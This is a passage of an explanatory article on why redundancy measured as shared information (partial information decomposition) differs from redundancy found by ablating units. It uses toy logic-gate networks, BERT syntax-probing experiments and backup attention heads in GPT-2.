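# Why redundancy measured as shared information differs from redundancy found by ablation

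## What do the two kinds of redundancy mean, and how is each measured?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs, and they often want to know whether a part is redundant. An attention head, for example, is a small component of a language model that moves information from one word of a text to another. Suppose two heads both carry the same fact, such as that the subject of a sentence is plural. Can an engineer remove one of them without harming the model's predictions?

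Even when two heads carry the same fact, the rest of the network may depend on only one of them, and removing that one then does damage. Removing a head may also do little harm because a different head, which contributed nothing before, takes over its job. Researchers therefore work with two notions of redundancy. Observational redundancy is information about some target, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, that more than one unit of the intact model carries. A unit is any part that researchers can measure or alter separately (a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer), and the intact model is the trained network running without interference. Measuring observational redundancy takes only recordings of the network as it runs. Causal redundancy means that removing one unit does little harm because another unit supplies its effect, so measuring it requires interfering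 with the network.

### Information shared between two sources

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, has an entropy of exactly one bit. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when one learns another variable. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948: the fall from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. So

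$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Let $Y$ be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If $X$ is a perfect copy of $Y$, knowing $X$ leaves no uncertainty about $Y$, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If $X$ is an unrelated coin toss, the mutual information is 0. If $X$ is a copy that is randomly flipped 11 percent of the time, about half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is about half a bit.

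With two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, mutual information gives the amount that each carries and the amount that they carry jointly, but not how much of it is the same information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the joint amount into four parts, a scheme that they called partial information decomposition (PID):

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

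$R$ is redundant information, available from either source. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one source, and $S$ is synergistic, available only to someone who has both. What a single source carries is its unique part plus the redundant part, which adds two constraints:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

If both sources are copies of a fair bit $Y$, each carries 1 bit, and together they still carry only 1 bit. Subtracting $R + U_1 = 1$ from $R + U_1 + U_2 + S = 1$ leaves $U_2 + S = 0$. If no part can be negative, $U_2$ and $S$ are both zero, so $R = 1$ and $U_1 = 0$, which means all of the information is redundant.

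Exclusive-or is the opposite case. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Either bit alone leaves $Y$ as uncertain as before, so $R + U_1 = 0$ and $R + U_2 = 0$. The two together determine $Y$, so the whole bit of information about $Y$ is synergistic.

Most cases combine several of the four parts. Williams and Beer gave an example where $Y$ has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. The first source shows only whether outcome 2 occurred, and the second shows only whether outcome 1 occurred. Each source carries 0.918 bits of information about $Y$, but about different outcomes, and all four parts are positive on Williams and Beer's measure.

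| Case | Each source alone | Both together | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three outcomes, Williams and Beer's measure | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Three outcomes, minimum mutual information | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |

The last row is there because there are several competing measures of redundancy. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) describes one of them, the minimum mutual information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the information the weaker source carries. For copied bits, every measure whose parts cannot be negative gives the same answer, because the derivation assumed only that the parts cannot be negative.

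In a real network, the sources are activations, the numbers that units output on a given input, and analysts have to estimate their probabilities. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, did this for a small classifier of handwritten digits. They restricted every activation to eight levels and computed the information terms from the frequencies on the training images. This was feasible because each layer had only five neurons. An attention head outputs dozens of continuous numbers at every word, and analysts usually have to discard most of them first. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe an analysis by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that kept one number per head and word, the length of the head's output vector. The analysis then decomposed the information that pairs of heads carry about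 activity at later time steps. If two heads are redundant on this measure, their output lengths rise and fall in a related way, but the heads may not carry the same fact about the text. Interpreting a redundancy score therefore requires knowing what the sources and the target were.

### Where the parts of a transformer meet

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in terms of a residual stream, the running sum at each token position of the original vector and everything that the layers have added to it. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from the stream at some positions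 and adds its output to the stream at others. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately and likewise adds its output back. At one position, with $a^l$ for the output of the attention layer and $m^l$ for that of the MLP layer,

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

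The important point for redundancy is that each part only adds its output to the residual stream. Two heads in the same layer do not receive each other's output, and a later layer receives the sum without a record of what each unit contributed. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head writes into a small subspace, often of 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write the same fact in directions that do not overlap, or in a single direction, where removing one head weakens the signal that later layers receive. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a change to one head may affect everything after it.

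### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. There are three common ways to choose that value. Suppose one of the numbers a head outputs is 5 on half of all prompts and 7 on the other half. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 6, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen prompt, which is 5 or 7. All three remove the number's information about the prompt, but they give later layers different inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero is not a special value for an activation. But the mean may also be a value that no prompt produces, like the 6 in this example. Resampling uses a value that does occur, though perhaps never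 alongside the rest of the current prompt's activations.

A mean depends on the texts that go into it, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses repeated blocks of tokens as the reference set when testing whether a model can continue a repeated sequence, and a sample of ordinary text when testing ordinary prediction. Random replacements are noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. The ablated layer's own contribution to the predicted token fell to about zero when averaged over these prompts, but the results of single replacements varied a great deal.

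Ablation removes everything a unit carries. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input, which the researcher chooses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but one unit gets its saved activation from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that unit carries something about the landmark that the model uses. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch doesn't change those properties. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a source prompt in Italian about the same building would instead locate where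 the model stores the language of the text.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has restored half the gap. Logits are better than probabilities here. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the same normalised score and notes that logits vary more smoothly across patches. Zhang and Nanda add that probabilities can miss units that work against the correct answer.

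One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and for redundant units the direction changes the result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose the output is correct if either head A or head B is in its clean state. Patching the clean activation of either head into the corrupted run repairs the output, so both heads appear important. Patching the corrupted activation of either head into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head is still clean. Damaging one head at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. The output fails only when both are damaged, which is why tests of causal redundancy compare single ablations with joint ones.

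*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that process both images and text, using questions where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. The ablated heads are those that promote the learned answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, among the examples where ablating all 21 of these heads flips the answer, 85.5 percent are not flipped by ablating any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the corresponding figure is 35.3 percent, and one head accounts for 60.3 percent of the group's effect. The paper treats these percentages as rates of redundancy, which probably overstates the redundancy. The same pattern would appear if each head added a little and none replaced another, as long as the learned answer's lead was large enough to survive the loss of any one head. The paper's own measurements suggest this, since single ablations cut that lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits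 even when the answer did not change. Counting flipped answers cannot distinguish heads that replace one another from a lead large enough to survive one loss. Distinguishing them requires measuring the interaction, which is the damage from joint ablation minus the sum of the damages from separate ablations, on a scale such as the logit difference.

### Direct and total effect

An ablation changes the output along two routes. The unit's own contribution disappears from the final sum, and later units, which now receive a different stream, change their contributions as well. McGrath and colleagues separate the routes with the notation of causal inference, in which $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ means forcing the variable $Z$ to the value $z'$ whatever its normal causes would have made it. Write $O$ for the output, usually a logit, and $M$ for all the other units, with $m$ for their activations in the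 intact model. The total effect of the change is

$$TE = O(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - O,$$

and the direct effect is

$$DE = O(\mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - O.$$

The second formula freezes every other unit at its intact activation, so that only the unit's own contribution can change.

Suppose that a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and that a later MLP layer, responding to the head's output, adds another 2. Setting the head's output to zero while the MLP layer is frozen lowers the logit by 3, which is the direct effect. If the MLP layer can respond, its contribution of 2 also disappears, and the total effect is a drop of 5. Suppose instead that a later unit responds to the loss of the head by adding 2 more than before. The direct effect is still a drop of 3, but the total effect is a drop of only 1. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation self-repair, and it makes a unit look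 less important under ablation than its share in the intact computation would suggest.

Direct effects take little compute because the stream is additive. If the scaling factor of the final normalisation step is held constant, the logits are a sum of one term per layer, and each layer's term comes from passing its output alone through the final matrix. For zero ablation, the direct effect is that term with the sign reversed. One can therefore compute it from a recording of the intact model, even though it is defined by an intervention. The total effect can't be computed this way, because it depends on how the later layers respond to the changed stream. A unit at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction, because its output can reach the prediction only through an attention head.

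### The formal contrast

Observational redundancy is a property of the joint distribution of two units' activations and a target, over some set of inputs, in the intact model. Some measures use only part of this distribution. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, defines redundancy as the most information that any variable can carry about the target while being less informative, in a precise sense, than each source. His measure uses each source's relation to the target and ignores how the sources relate to each other. Two copies of a bit that are each wrong 11 percent of the time therefore score the same whether their errors fall on the same inputs or on different ones. Neither the full distribution nor the part this measure uses contains information about later layers.

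A unit is causally redundant if ablating it has a small total effect on the output because of what another unit contributes. Ablating a unit that never affected the output also has little effect, but that unit is not redundant, because no other unit is the reason. Whether a unit counts as redundant also depends on the value that replaces it and on how harm is measured.

Shared information does not guarantee robustness to ablation. Riedl and Rosas write that redundant information provides robustness because it is found in multiple signals, which holds for an observer who is free to switch to the surviving signal. But the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, which may or may not make use of that signal. The term "redundant" also has other meanings. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, sort the heads of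 image-and-text models with two separate tests. They label a head "causally redundant" if replacing its output with matched random noise hardly changes the output of its layer, and "information redundant" if masking the image and the text hardly changes the head itself. They correctly observe that a head can be rich in information and still have negligible influence. But their first label means weak influence and their second means little information, and neither requires a second head that duplicates the first.

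Two networks can have the same observational redundancy but suffer different damage from ablation, depending on how they combine their units and what value replaces the ablated one. Suppose two units both equal a fair bit $Y$, so that their observational redundancy is 1 bit and the intact model visits only the states (0,0) and (1,1). One network outputs the OR of the two units, and another outputs their AND. Both networks output $Y$ in these two states, so no amount of recording from the intact model could distinguish them. If the first unit is ablated by setting it to 0, the state becomes (0,1) when $Y = 1$. The OR network is still always correct, but the AND network is wrong on every input with $Y = 1$. If the unit is set to 1 instead, the state becomes (1,0) when $Y = 0$, so the AND network is always correct and the OR network is wrong on every input with $Y = 0$. If the unit is replaced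 with a randomly resampled bit, each network errs on a quarter of its inputs.

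## Why can two units carry the same information without being interchangeable?

The OR and AND networks are two of exactly four networks that produce identical recordings. In the other two, one of the units has no effect on the output.

### Four rules behind one set of recordings

The two units, $X_1$ and $X_2$, both copy a fair bit $S$, and the network's output $Y$ also equals $S$. The whole bit of information they carry about $Y$ is therefore redundant, as with the copied bits earlier.

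A rule that computes $Y$ from two bits must specify an output for each of four input pairs. In the recordings, (0,0) gives 0 and (1,1) gives 1, but (0,1) and (1,0) never occur. Each of these two missing pairs could give 0 or 1, so four rules fit the recordings. Ablating one unit produces the missing pairs, and the damage therefore depends on outputs that the recordings don't determine. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of inputs on which the output still equals $S$.

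| Rule | Output for (0,1) | Output for (1,0) | $X_1$ set to 0 | $X_2$ set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = X_1$ | 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| $Y = X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Only the OR network is causally redundant under this ablation. The AND network fails if either unit is set to 0. In a network that outputs $X_1$, the second unit carries the relevant information but has no effect on the output. Other replacement values would change the percentages, as they did for OR and AND earlier, but the observational redundancy is 1 bit in every row.

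A single artificial neuron that outputs 1 when $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ exceeds a threshold can implement all four rules. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives OR and a threshold of 1.5 gives AND. With the threshold at 0.5, setting one weight to 0 makes the output depend only on the other unit. The two units behave the same way in all four networks, and only the weights and threshold of the neuron that receives their outputs differ.

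The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of copies. Three copies can form eight input triples, but only two appear in the recordings, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit. One is a majority vote, which is still right on every input when any one unit is set to 0, but wrong on half of the inputs when two are. Another outputs 1 when an odd number of units are 1. It is wrong on half of the inputs when one unit is set to 0, but right on every input when two are. Longer recordings would not help. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that observation can't reveal how a mechanism responds to combinations of inputs that never occur, even when we know which variables feed into which.

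Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have been enough. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) described how it could arise in a network when two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. The second push adds almost nothing, so ablating either neuron alone changes little. But Mueller also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when one effect has several causes, their contributions are usually additive.

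When a network adds two units that carry the same information, recordings of its activity don't determine how much damage removing each unit would do. Suppose the output is $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, with weights that sum to 1. As long as both units equal $S$, the output equals $S$ whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Setting $X_1$ to 0 when $S = 1$ lowers the output by $w_1$, which is 0.5 in the first network and 0.9 in the second. Infinitely many networks therefore fit the same recordings, and each divides the damage differently between the units. The same problem arises in regression when two predictors always move together.

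### How copies and bystanders arise

Units often share information because something earlier in the network drives both of them. In "The keys to the cabinet", two attention heads may both attend to the word "keys" and encode that the subject is plural. Their outputs are then correlated even though neither head affects the other, and you can't tell from the correlation which output the later layers use. Janzing and colleagues reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a common cause can make it positive between two variables even when neither influences the other.

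How much can a bystander know? Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, analyses an output that copies $X_2$ and ignores $X_1$, and varies how often the two units agree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the inputs, the bystander's information about the output, in bits, is

$$I(X_1;Y) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is 0 at $q = 0.5$ and one bit when the units always agree, but $X_1$ does not affect the output at any value of $q$.

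The usual way of dividing information between two sources goes wrong here too. By the chain rule,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y \mid X_1).$$

With perfect copies, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the bystander $X_1$ gets all the credit. Starting from $X_2$ instead gives all the credit to $X_2$. Ay's remedy is to merge two values of a unit if switching between them never changes the output, whatever the other unit's value, and to count only the information that remains. Under $Y = X_2$ the two values of $X_1$ merge, so $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets the whole bit in either order. This works because the output rule is taken as given, including its outputs for pairs of values that never occur, which recordings cannot provide. The remedy also doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Under both rules, each unit affects the output for some value of the other, so no values merge and the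 credit still goes to whichever unit comes first.

It is easy to find units in trained networks that carry information without affecting the output. Researchers usually detect information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) combined probes with activation patching in vision transformers that count objects. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In the final layer, probes could read the number of objects with high accuracy from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

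The usual design of a vision transformer helps explain the final-layer result. The model makes its prediction from a separate token, and information still in the object tokens at the end comes too late to reach it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as "leftover" information from earlier processing. Such information should be common in any model with a residual stream. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret, because a low probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe was too simple to extract it.

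Two copies of the same information can also both matter without being interchangeable, because different later units read them. Suppose one head writes "plural" along the first coordinate of the residual stream and another head writes it along the second. A later unit that selects "is" or "are" reads only the first coordinate, and another that selects "it" or "they" reads only the second. Removing the first head then impairs the choice of verb but not the choice of pronoun, even though the second head still carries the information the verb needs. An experimenter who tested only verbs would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the second head.

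### Syntax stored twice in BERT

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a text. They first measured whether its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at a given layer, store grammatical structure more than once. They split each token's 768-number embedding at the fourth layer into halves of 384. The property they tested for was the word's depth in the parse tree, a diagram of how the words of a sentence depend on one another.

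Counting frequencies doesn't work for vectors this large, so Tucker and colleagues trained a neural network to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information, using 5,000 examples from a standard collection of parsed sentences. They did this for the original BERT, a version trained further on question answering, and one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The results are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

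| Model | First half | Second half | Whole embedding | Halves added, minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Sentence inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In terms of the decomposition, the last column is $(R+U_1)+(R+U_2)-(R+U_1+U_2+S)$, which simplifies to $R - S$, where $S$ now stands for synergy. A positive value means there is more redundancy than synergy, and if synergy can't be negative, the redundancy is at least as large as the value. The exact size is less certain, since a difference between lower bounds is not a bound. If the estimator missed more of the information in the whole embedding than in the halves, the column overstates the overlap. But the second half alone carried nearly as much information as the whole in all three models, so only a large error would overturn the conclusion that the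 halves overlap.

This duplication can make a common test of whether a model uses what a probe finds misleading. The experimenter trains a probe to predict the parse from the embedding, picks an ambiguous sentence, and alters its embedding in small steps until the probe predicts the other parse. The remaining layers then process the altered embedding. If the model's answer doesn't change, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the parse.

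But suppose the embedding holds two copies of the parse, and the probe has learned to use the second while the model uses the first. Either copy is enough for the probe, so which one it learns to use is arbitrary. The procedure changes only the copy that affects the probe. In the notation of the four rules, it turns (1,1) into (1,0), and a network that computes $Y = X_1$ still outputs 1. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the model does not use the information, because the procedure left the model's copy unchanged.

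Tucker and colleagues addressed this problem by using dropout to make the probe read every copy. During training, a dropout layer sets a different random selection of the embedding's numbers to zero for each batch of examples. A probe that relies on a single copy fails whenever dropout sets that copy to zero, so the probe learns to rely on several. The experimenters switch dropout off before they alter any embeddings, and the alteration then reaches all the copies that the probe has learned to read.

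The difference was clearest in the question-answering model. One set of 256 prompts had the form "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", where the answer depends on whether "the women" belongs with "the men" or starts a new clause. Tucker and colleagues used probes to alter the embeddings at the second layer. Standard probes shifted the model's predictions by at most 2 percent, while probes trained with half of their inputs dropped shifted them by roughly 20 percent. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found no sign that this model used syntax. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting parses, so greater probe accuracy does not explain the larger shift.

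Two findings suggest that the larger shift came from syntax rather than simply from disturbing more of the embedding. Altering the embedding towards one parse or the other moved the answers in opposite directions, as a syntactic effect should. On a separate set of 288 prompts, altering the embeddings towards the correct parse usually improved the model's answers. In the sentence-inference models, however, no alteration made with the probes shifted predictions by more than 1 percent at any dropout rate, although the embeddings contained about as much syntactic information as those of the other models. These models gave the same answer to every ambiguous prompt, so the test had little chance of detecting a weak influence.

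Results from related methods give some reason for caution. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) used several kinds of syntactic probe to alter the embeddings of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and only one kind changed its continuations as expected. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used standard nonlinear probes to alter embeddings, both for variables that a model should use and for one that it should not. Every alteration disrupted the model's output, even for the irrelevant variable, and almost none produced the answer that the altered variable implied. The probes in that test had no dropout, so it doesn't refute Tucker and colleagues' result, but it does show that a change in output is weak evidence that a model uses a variable unless the output changes to the answer that the altered variable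 implies.

A second, independently trained probe offers a partial check. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) used separate sets of examples to train the probes that guide a change to BERT and the probes that assess it. If the assessing probe still detects the old value, a copy has survived. The failure that Tucker and colleagues describe can also explain why probe scores and behaviour often diverge. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntax probes with 67 grammar tests, in which a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. Only 26 of the tests had at least one model with significantly better probe scores on the pairs it got right than on the pairs it got wrong. The models may not have used the structure that the probes recovered, or they may have used a different encoding of it.

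### Source redundancy and mechanistic redundancy

In their work on information decomposition, *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) distinguished source redundancy, which already appears as a correlation between the inputs, from mechanistic redundancy, which arises from how the output depends on them. They gave no rigorous definition that separates the two in every case, but when the inputs are independent and the redundancy is still positive, they attribute all of it to the mechanism.

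OR with two independent fair bits is such a case. All four input pairs now occur equally often, and $Y$ is 1 in three of them, so $H(Y) = 0.811$ bits. If $X_1 = 1$, the output is certainly 1. If $X_1 = 0$, the output equals $X_2$, and a full bit of uncertainty remains. On average the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, which gives

$$I(X_1;Y) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 0.811.$$

By symmetry, $X_2$ also carries 0.311 bits. The minimum-mutual-information measure therefore gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic. The inputs share no information about each other, but they are redundant because a 1 in either input leads to the same conclusion about the output.

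AND has the same decomposition as OR, because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) reports these values for AND under three different definitions of shared information. But the two networks respond differently to ablation. With one input set to 0, each network still matches its intact output on 75 percent of inputs. With both set to 0, AND stays at 75 percent, but OR falls to 25 percent.

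Mechanistic redundancy is calculated entirely from the observed frequencies of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, without any intervention. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) splits the redundancy of an AND gate into source redundancy, which comes from the correlation between the inputs, and a remainder, and tracks both as the correlation changes. With independent inputs, all of the redundancy is in the remainder. With identical fair inputs, all of it is source redundancy, exactly 1 bit. In that case AND, OR, $Y = X_1$ and $Y = X_2$ produce the same frequencies, so the formula gives no mechanistic redundancy for any of them, even though their mechanisms differ.

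Specialists also disagree about whether independent sources can share information about a target at all. Harder and colleagues were arguing against an earlier view that they cannot. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) shows that accepting mechanistic redundancy has a price. Consider three requirements:

- Two independent bits have no redundancy about a target that consists of the pair itself.
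- Discarding detail from the target never increases redundancy.
- Mechanistic redundancy can exist.

OR discards detail from the pair, so the first two requirements imply that its redundancy can't exceed zero when the inputs are independent. This contradicts the third requirement. The minimum-mutual-information measure avoids the contradiction by violating the first requirement. Each input bit carries 1 bit of information about the pair, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the two inputs describe different halves of the target. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat this measure as an upper bound except for Gaussian variables. A high score doesn't show that two units are correlated, let alone copies.

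Harder and colleagues' own measure follows the mechanism more closely. They considered two dice numbered 0 to 5 and the target $\alpha D_1 + D_2$. For independent dice, the redundancy is zero when $\alpha = 6$, because every pair of rolls gives a different total and the total therefore reveals both rolls. It is positive when $\alpha = 1$, where many pairs give the same total. When the dice always match, however, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits for every value of $\alpha$, so the correlation between the dice hides any difference between the mechanisms. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that a measure cannot isolate mechanistic redundancy if it stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of outcomes, as some theorists require, because different mechanisms can produce the same distribution up to relabelling.

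### When observation fixes the effect of an ablation

Recordings of the intact model can sometimes determine what an ablation will do. For two units, the calculation is

$$P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_1=0)) = \sum_{x_2} P(x_2)\,P(Y=y \mid X_1=0,\,X_2=x_2).$$

The formula averages the output's behavior when $X_1 = 0$ over the values of $X_2$, weighting each value by how often it normally occurs. This differs from averaging over only the inputs where $X_1$ is 0. Suppose the rule is OR and two fair units agree on 90 percent of inputs. Among the inputs where $X_1 = 0$, the output is 1 only 10 percent of the time, because $X_2$ is usually 0 as well. Forcing $X_1$ to 0 on all inputs leaves $X_2$ at 1 on half of them, so the output is 1 on 50 percent of inputs, as the formula correctly gives. The formula is valid under three conditions.

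Predicting the effect of ablation from observation requires data with every relevant combination of unit values. For the OR network, the formula uses the output at (0,1), which is never observed if the units always agree. If they almost always agree, the prediction is possible but takes a lot of data. Two units that agree on 99.9 percent of inputs disagree on only about 100 of 100,000 inputs, or about 50 each for (0,1) and (1,0). Observation is therefore least informative about ablation when two units duplicate each other most closely.

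The units and the output must have no hidden common cause. Every activation in a network can be recorded, but most analyses cover only a few units, so a common cause can still be missed. Suppose an unrecorded third unit copies $S$ and alone determines the output, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ are imperfect copies of $S$ that sometimes disagree. The recordings contain all four pairs of values, and the output varies with both units, so the formula predicts damage from ablating $X_1$, but the ablation causes none. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) gives a related result for larger systems: observed and interventional distributions are close when little information flows from the rest of the system into the units that the experimenter sets. Units inside a network rarely meet this condition, because the network's input drives both them and their neighbours.

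Under these conditions, an analyst can compute the effect of an ablation without performing it, but needs to know the output for every combination of unit values. The redundancy score is not enough, as the OR and AND examples with independent inputs showed. The two kinds of redundancy agree when the units share the information and the later layers produce the right output from the surviving copy alone.

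The remaining condition is that the surviving units do not respond to the ablation. The formula uses the normal frequencies $P(x_2)$, which is correct for two heads in the same layer. But a head in a later layer may change its activation in response to the ablation, and the normal frequencies then no longer apply. A unit that had the same activation in every recording, and so carried no information, may begin to supply the missing bit.

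## How does a silent component take over after an ablation?

A unit can stay silent in the intact model and still take over after an ablation if its output makes up whatever the other units have left missing. Let $S$ be +1 or −1 with equal chance. One unit copies $S$, a second unit outputs the difference between $S$ and the first unit, and the output adds the two:

$$X_1 = S, \qquad X_2 = S - X_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2.$$

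In the intact system, $X_2$ is 0 on every input. A constant carries no information, so $X_2$ shares none with $Y$, and the observational redundancy is zero. The whole bit of information about $Y$ is unique to $X_1$.

Ablating $X_1$ by setting it to 0 makes the second unit $S - 0 = S$, so the output is $0 + S = S$, as before. Any other replacement value $x'$ gives the same result, because $x' + (S - x') = S$. Setting only $X_2$ to 0 also changes nothing, since it was already 0. But if both units are set to 0, the output is 0 on every input. When $S = 1$, the joint ablation lowers the output by 1 and neither separate ablation lowers it, so the entire loss comes from the interaction. This system has causal redundancy without observational redundancy, the reverse of the AND network.

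In the intact system, $S$ reaches the second unit, $X_2$, by two routes, one direct and one through $X_1$, which have opposite signs and cancel. Ablating $X_1$ removes one route, so $S$ appears in $X_2$'s activation. The ablation creates no information and only changes which unit passes $S$ on. If $X_2$ could read $S$ only through $X_1$, the ablation would cut off its access to $S$, and it could not restore the signal. Philosophers of causation call this arrangement preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and thereby prevents a second cause from acting.

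The formula for predicting ablations from recordings wrongly gives an output of 0 here, because $X_2$ is always 0 in the recordings.

How much a backup restores also depends on how it responds to the replacement value. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example, in which the second unit outputs 0 if $X_1 = S$ and outputs $S$ otherwise. If $X_1$ is set to 0, the second unit fully restores the output. If $X_1$ is set to $-S$, which resampling does half the time, the output is $-S + S = 0$, whereas the subtracting unit would have restored it to $S$.

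A transformer can easily contain such a backup. Ablating a head does not erase the information it read from earlier positions, so later heads can still read that information there.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". In a run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model got 79.7 percent of the prompts right. Wang and colleagues' explanation covers 26 heads in seven classes. Three of these heads, the name-movers, do most of the final step, copying "Mary" to the output. When these three are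 ablated, another class of heads, the backup name-movers, takes over the copying.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this hand-off again. When they set the outputs of the three primaries to zero, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads to that difference rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The backups contributed gradually more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the primaries, while randomly chosen comparison heads barely changed. Ablating the primaries and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which is a large interaction.

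The comparison with the two-unit example is inexact in two ways. The backups were not completely silent in the intact model, where they already contributed +0.57. They contributed an extra 1.11 after the ablation, but when Gong and colleagues froze them at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by only 0.57, probably because units after the backups made up for some of the loss.

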